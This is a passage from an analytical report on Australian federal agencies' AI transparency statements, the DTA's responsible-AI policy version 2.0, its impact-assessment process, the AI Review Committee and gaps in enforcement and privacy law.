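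The statements are short, with a median of 498 words, compared with 4,379 for the privacy policies of 50 popular mobile apps that the study used for comparison. But they are just as hard to read. Their median Flesch-Kincaid score was 14.16, and the privacy policies scored 14.07. The scale uses sentence length and syllables per word to estimate the years of schooling a reader needs, and a score of 14 corresponds to about two years of university. Long official names account for some of the difficulty, and an agency can hardly avoid using its own name.

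The researchers tested whether agencies wrote in plain language, as the standard required, by having OpenAI's GPT-5 language model score each statement out of four. The average was 1.55. Every statement earned the point for inclusive language and 52% earned the point for using words such as "we" and "you", but only 5% earned the point for avoiding jargon and none earned the point for using simple words. Fifty other documents from the same government websites averaged 1.84, only slightly higher.

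These scores deserve less weight than the reading grades. The model classified "prepare" and "assess" as bureaucratic words, a standard that few adults' writing would meet, and sometimes marked agencies down for abbreviations in the official names of laws. A researcher checked ten of the model's results and mostly agreed with them (Cohen's kappa was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but ten is a small sample.

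Pan and colleagues also noticed that agencies dealing with vulnerable people tended to describe what they did not do with AI. Services Australia, for instance, said it did not use AI to process claims and that humans made the final decisions. These agencies rarely explained how the human check worked or how often staff overruled the AI. Smaller agencies often relied on a larger department's computer systems, so a reader might have to consult two statements to learn how one agency used AI.

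Pan and colleagues conclude that the regime serves "organisational accountability". The statements identify who governs AI in an agency and set out the limits of what the agency does with it, but they are not designed to let anyone examine a particular system. Pan and colleagues do not regard this as a failure, and attribute the disappointment to readers who expected technical detail. This is too generous to the Digital Transformation Agency, which said in its original standard that the statements should make it easier to understand how agencies adopt AI. A member of the public who wants to know whether AI affects their pension is asking for that kind of understanding, and does not need technical detail.

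### Changes and shared wording

Both studies examined the statements at a single point in time, and agencies can overwrite a web page without leaving a record of the change. To record changes, Swift (2025) set up a program that saves a copy of every statement daily, as part of *APS AI Tracker*, a project at the Australian National University. The record begins on 11 November 2025. By 12 June 2026 it contained 436 changes across 112 statements, according to APS AI Tracker's *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*.

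Many of the changes are trivial. In June, Treasury again revised its passage about the public, mainly by splitting one sentence in two. But some agencies now tell readers much more. APS AI Tracker's *Timeline* shows that the communications regulator once said briefly that it did not plan to use AI in services that the public might interact with or be significantly affected by. It replaced this with a long account of how it uses AI, including to support decisions and to help build computer systems, some of which the public uses.

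The tracker has also found 175 passages that recur in more than one statement. The APS AI Tracker's *The template effect* gives the Department of Home Affairs an originality score of 23%, meaning that more than three quarters of the department's text also appears elsewhere or comes from a template. The accounting and auditing standards boards, whose offices had complied within a day of hearing about the requirement, score 10% and 9%.

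Swift blames a model statement published by the DTA, which he says many agencies adopted "almost wholesale". The data only partly support this, because just five of the recurring passages also appear in the DTA's own statement. Agencies may have copied from one another or from internal drafts, and the tracker cannot show who wrote a passage first. The most striking score, 0% for the health department, is probably an error. The tracker lists the department under both its old and new names, so it may be comparing the department's statement with itself.

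Originality is a poor guide to quality. The federal police's statement scores 99% for originality, but Weatherall and colleagues found it among the hardest to interpret. Standard wording would help readers compare agencies if the standard's questions were clear.

### The rewritten standard

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) changed those questions in mid-2026. Its website still had the old standard in May and had the new one by August. Agencies must now state separately whether the public may interact directly with their AI and whether it may significantly affect the public, and they must give a brief overview wherever the answer is yes. The DTA also removed the words "without human review" from these requirements. That is arguably the bigger improvement, because an agency that uses AI to score grant applications now has to disclose a significant effect even if an official approves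 every result. Treasury's 2025 sentence would not comply with the new standard.

Weatherall and colleagues had also wanted agencies to report separately any decisions that AI makes without human involvement, and to list the laws they had considered when designing and using AI. The DTA adopted neither idea, and it dropped compliance with legislation from the compulsory contents. That omission may matter little to readers, because the statements already had many passages on compliance. Agencies "should" link to the statement from their website's global menu, but they are still not required to.

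Agencies still do not have to list their individual uses of AI, though they may choose to publish a register. Weatherall and colleagues had found specific examples the most useful information in the statements, and wanted every agency to describe its uses. Under the new standard, a person refused a grant or a visa should be able to find out whether the agency uses AI that significantly affects the public, but may still be unable to find out whether it was used in their own case.

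## December 2025 to December 2026: the second version and the question of enforcement

The Digital Transformation Agency published version 2.0 of its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* on 1 December 2025, and it took effect two weeks later. Most of the additions concern an agency's internal work: who is accountable for each use of AI, how the agency assesses the risks and what records it keeps. The policy also refers to enabling "accelerated and sustainable adoption".

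### The new duties and their dates

The first new duty was to adopt a strategic position on AI by 15 June 2026. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight* asks agencies to emphasise how they can identify and embrace opportunities for AI, so this is hardly a safeguard. The safeguards come six months later. By 15 December 2026, each agency must:

- name an accountable owner for every in-scope use, meaning one that meets the policy's risk criteria
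- create an internal register of these uses and send it to the DTA every six months
- start checking new uses against the criteria and assessing the impact of those in scope
- train all staff in responsible use of AI, which version 1.1 only recommended
- give staff and the public ways to report AI safety concerns, and set up a process for handling incidents.

The last two duties come from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Preparedness and operations*, which still only recommends the government's technical standard for AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* sets a later deadline of 30 April 2027 for existing uses that an agency has not yet assessed.

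As of early December 2026, the most important parts of version 2.0 are not yet compulsory. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) has asked agencies to act sooner where practicable, but many seem to be using the time allowed. When the Department of Social Services expanded its transparency statement in February, it listed most of the policy's requirements as "In development", according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. The DTA had already tested a draft of the assessment tool with 21 volunteer agencies in late 2024.

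### Which uses are in scope

The appendices published with the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* put a use of AI in scope if it meets any one of five criteria:

- its use, misuse or failure could cause more than insignificant harm to people, organisations, the environment or the collective rights of cultural groups
- it will materially influence administrative decisions that affect any of them
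- the public may interact directly with the AI, or feel a significant effect from it, without human review
- its designers intend it to use personal, sensitive or security classified information
- the DTA directs that it is an elevated risk.

These criteria are fairly broad. The second is close to HTI's proposal to cover automation that is a material factor in a decision. The criterion applies even if an official makes the final decision. The fourth covers many ordinary tools. The policy excludes incidental uses, such as grammar checkers, and early experiments that risk no harm and do not commit the agency to going ahead.

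But the criteria apply only to AI, and the DTA kept the OECD definition of AI. A program that divides annual income by 26 would still not need an assessment, however much harm it did.

The DTA also left the policy's coverage unchanged. Under its *Implementation* (2025), non-corporate entities must apply version 2.0 and corporate entities are "encouraged" to, so the National Disability Insurance Agency, a corporate entity, can still choose not to. Weatherall and colleagues confirm that the exemptions for the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community are the same as before. The Department of Home Affairs and the federal police are exempt only for their intelligence work, so the policy still covers the department's visa processing.

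### A welfare tool under version 2.0

A department that pays benefits might want to use a model trained on past claims to rank new claims by how likely they are to contain an error. Staff would check the highest-ranked claims before paying them. The tool would not reject anyone, but people near the top of the list would wait longer for their money. If past checks concentrated on people with irregular earnings, the model may keep ranking their claims highly.

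The tool uses personal information, so it is in scope, and the department must record this during the design phase. An assessing officer then fills in the questionnaire. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), this may be a risk specialist or someone from the business area introducing the tool. An approving officer "with appropriate authority" reviews the assessment, and consulting experts is "not mandatory". The accountable owner of the tool may take either role, so the manager who answers for the project may also approve its assessment.

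In the first stage, the officer assesses inherent risk, which is the risk with only the department's standard controls in place. The officer rates the likelihood and consequence of eight risks, and a matrix converts each pair of ratings into low, medium or high. These ratings require considerable judgement. The consequence table in the Digital Transformation Agency's *10. Human-centred values* classes unfair discrimination as "minor" if it affects a small number of people and "moderate" if it causes noticeable harm to certain individuals or groups. The officer can only estimate which description fits, because the tool has not yet ranked any claims.

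The eight risks are poor access to services, discrimination, stereotyping, two kinds of privacy problem, two kinds of security problem, and loss of public confidence. The list has no separate risk for the tool getting people's cases wrong. An officer worried about needless delays would have to enter them under access or public confidence. The full assessment has a section on reliability, but the department must complete it only if at least one initial rating is medium or high.

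| Inherent risk | What happens inside the department | What the DTA receives |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The approving officer can end the assessment after the first stage | An entry in the six-monthly register |
| Medium | The department completes the full assessment and considers oversight by a board or senior executive | An entry in the register |
| High | As well as the full assessment, the accountable official receives a report, a board or senior executive must oversee the tool, and the department reviews it at least once a year | An entry in the register, and an email once the department has decided to deploy the tool |

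A department that gets a medium or high rating can also abandon the tool or, under the Digital Transformation Agency's *4. Threshold assessment outcome*, change the tool's scope or function until every risk is low. This is sensible if the department actually makes the tool safer, for example by removing a variable that stands in for disability. But it also gives a team short of time a reason to describe the tool more modestly.

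The critics' main objection to self-assessment therefore still applies, because the department chooses both officers, sets the rating and decides whether to proceed. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) may also learn of high-risk uses later than before. Version 1.1 required an agency to email the DTA when it identified a new high-risk use. The DTA's *Standard for accountability* keeps that wording in its summary of officials' duties, but its detailed rule requires the email only when the agency "has decided to deploy".

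The register is still an improvement. In 2024 the ADM+S researchers complained that agencies did not have to find out what AI they were using. Agencies must now at least record their in-scope uses. Each entry gives the tool's purpose, its owner, the criteria it met and its risk ratings before and after safeguards. If three agencies rated a claim-ranking tool as high risk and a fourth rated a similar one as low, the DTA could notice and ask why, and the accountable official would have to respond. But the DTA does not automatically receive the assessment itself, and the policy gives it no power to change a rating.

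The public would see much less. Under the rewritten transparency standard, the department would have to say whether its AI may significantly affect the public and give a brief overview, but it would not have to publish the register or the assessment. Under the DTA's guidance, agencies should tell people how to dispute an administrative action involving AI and have someone who can answer questions about it in a court or tribunal. This is good advice, but a claimant whose payment is late may not know that a model put them near the top of the list.

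The Department of Veterans' Affairs has disclosed a tool that is at least loosely similar. According to an AI-written summary in APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs*, the tool uses AI to analyse the text of claim responses, while staff remain responsible for decisions. The department is apparently exempt from all the steps above because it is part of the defence portfolio. It disclosed the tool in a February 2026 revision of its statement, which also dropped earlier commitments to monitor AI use and to review the statement every year.

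### The AI Review Committee

The government responded to the demand for outside review with the AI Review Committee, which the finance minister, Katy Gallagher, announced in November 2025 as part of the AI Plan for the Australian Public Service. The plan is mostly about getting public servants to use AI. Gallagher promised every public servant secure access to generative AI and told each agency to appoint a chief AI officer by July 2026, as reported in iTnews' *Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee* (2025). Of the plan's $225.2 million in funding over four years, $166.4 million is for a shared AI platform and assistant for public servants, and $7.7 million is for the DTA to strengthen AI governance and set up the committee (Department of Finance, 2026).

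The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) named six members on 22 June:

- Chris Fechner, chief executive of the DTA, who chairs the committee
- Kate Conroy, general manager of the AI Safety Institute in the industry department
- Carly Kind, the Privacy Commissioner
- Michelle McGuinness, the National Cyber Security Coordinator
- Jo Talbot, an acting deputy commissioner at the Australian Public Service Commission
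- Andrew Watson, a deputy commissioner and chief data officer at the Australian Taxation Office.

The committee cannot stop an agency from using AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *About the AI Review Committee* describes the committee's advice as "expert and non-binding" and says agencies remain responsible for the risks. Before deployment, the committee advises on new uses that an agency rates as high risk or considers highly sensitive, novel or complex. It can also look at a serious incident, but only after the agency has finished its own response.

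The relevant rating is residual risk, the risk that remains after the agency has added safeguards. If the welfare department rated its ranking tool as high risk, then added a monthly check for bias and lowered the rating to medium, the DTA would get an email but the committee would not have to see the tool. Outside experts could help judge whether a monthly check is enough. The policy's own rules for high-risk uses do not mention the committee or require agencies to refer anything to it.

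This falls short of the independent approval HTI wanted. All six members work for the federal government, and one comes from the tax office, which itself uses AI. Even the advisory committee in New South Wales includes independent experts alongside public servants, according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*.

Kind may be the most useful member because her office regulates privacy and can investigate agencies. The arrangement is slightly awkward, since she could advise on a system that her office later has to investigate.

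The committee was due to hold its first meeting in late June and then publish its terms of reference. iTnews reported that it should be fully operational by late 2026 and reach full maturity in early 2027, so for now any assessment of it should rely more on its design than on its record.

*Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the government scrapped a planned advisory body of AI experts within months of announcing it, after spending almost $200,000 searching for members. The AI Review Committee, a separate body, went ahead. Johnson also reports that in 2025 the government dropped its plan for ten mandatory economy-wide guardrails on AI.

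### Enforcement without penalties

Like version 1.1, version 2.0 sets no penalty for breaking its mandatory requirements. In February 2026 Weatherall and colleagues asked the DTA to consider what the consequences of a breach should be, or at least to mark statements it considered inadequate. In the public register it launched the next month, the DTA disclaims any such judgement.

The courts could fill only part of this gap. If the welfare department never assesses its ranking tool and an official cancels someone's benefit after a check, the claimant can still challenge the cancellation on ordinary grounds, such as that the official ignored relevant evidence. If no official was involved, the claimant may have a stronger case, because the DTA accepts in its guidance that an agency generally needs express authority in legislation to automate a decision under an Act. But the claimant probably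 could not win just by showing that the assessment was missing. Weatherall and colleagues cite two cases from the 1980s, *Kioa v West* and *Minister for Arts v Peko-Wallsend*, as evidence that courts are reluctant to grant a remedy for breach of a policy.

The Auditor-General, who reports to Parliament on how agencies perform, can examine an agency's use of AI without waiting for an injured person to bring a claim. The office audited the Australian Taxation Office's governance of AI in a report published in February 2025. Such audits cover few agencies, usually come after the event and end in recommendations, not orders. Version 2.0 should make them easier, because an auditor can ask for the register, pick a tool and check whether the agency completed the assessment before deployment. The standard for accountability encourages owners to keep records for this purpose. A duty that carries no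 penalty is more useful if someone is likely to check compliance, and this may be the best argument for the new paperwork.

Parliamentary committees can question officials in public but are often slow to get results. The Senate committee on adopting AI finished its report in November 2024, but the government did not table the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government response* (2026) until 1 April 2026. Parliament appointed a new joint committee on AI on 20 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

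A recent dispute over aged care shows that these outside checks can force a change, but only after a long delay. For most of a year, an automated tool determined older people's support packages, and staff could not override results they thought were wrong. *No more Robodebt* (2026), published in The Medical Republic, reports that the independent MP Kate Chaney credits complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a Senate revolt with forcing a change. She said the fix applied only to results that were "clearly incorrect". Patricia Sparrow, who heads the seniors' group COTA Australia, said that older people had been "carrying the risk". The article does not describe the tool as AI. If the tool applies a fixed formula, version 2.0 would not have required an assessment.

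### The privacy duty and the missing law

A legal duty to disclose automated decisions begins on 10 December 2026, five days before the DTA's main deadline. Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* explains that bodies regulated by the Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies the kinds of automated decisions they make and the kinds of personal information they use in them. The duty applies where the automation could significantly affect a person's rights or interests, and is not limited to generative AI or fully automated decisions. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision-making* identifies the rules as Australian Privacy Principles 1.7 to 1.9, which Parliament added in 2024.

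This duty is stronger than the DTA's transparency standard because it can cover simple automation that the DTA's definition of AI leaves out, and because it is part of an Act that the Information Commissioner enforces. The Commissioner's office consulted on how to interpret the duty through the OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), and promised guidance by September, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* (2026). One difficult question is how closely a program must be tied to a decision. The duty clearly covers a tool that calculates a benefit, but it is less clear whether it covers one that only chooses which claims to check. Even where the duty applies, it requires only a general description in a privacy policy, not a notice to the person affected.

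Weatherall and colleagues note an argument that freedom of information law already requires some of this disclosure. Agencies must publish their "operational information", which includes the rules and guidelines they use to make decisions affecting the public. This requirement could arguably cover some uses of AI.

The government has promised but not yet delivered the broader legal framework that the Robodebt commission recommended. In July 2026 the industry minister, Tim Ayres, said the Attorney-General would work towards "a clear code of practice" across the public service, with a person always in the chain of decision-making (Ikonomou, *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*). A code of practice need not be law, and if it is not, it could have the same weakness as the DTA policy. Lizzie O'Shea of Digital Rights Watch welcomed the government's plans, but she was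 commenting on the long-delayed reform of privacy law, not version 2.0.

Chaney's private member's bill would go much further. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess the risks of significant automated action, explain automated decisions to the people affected and allow human override in high-risk cases. The bill would also create a public register of systems and allow the Commonwealth Ombudsman to review and audit them. If it covered the welfare department's ranking tool, outsiders could find the tool on the register and the Ombudsman could examine it.

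The bill's prospects look poor. OPAX lists it as still before Parliament and records no stage since Chaney introduced it on 7 September. Of the five other bills it lists under her name, four have dropped off the parliamentary agenda and one is still pending.
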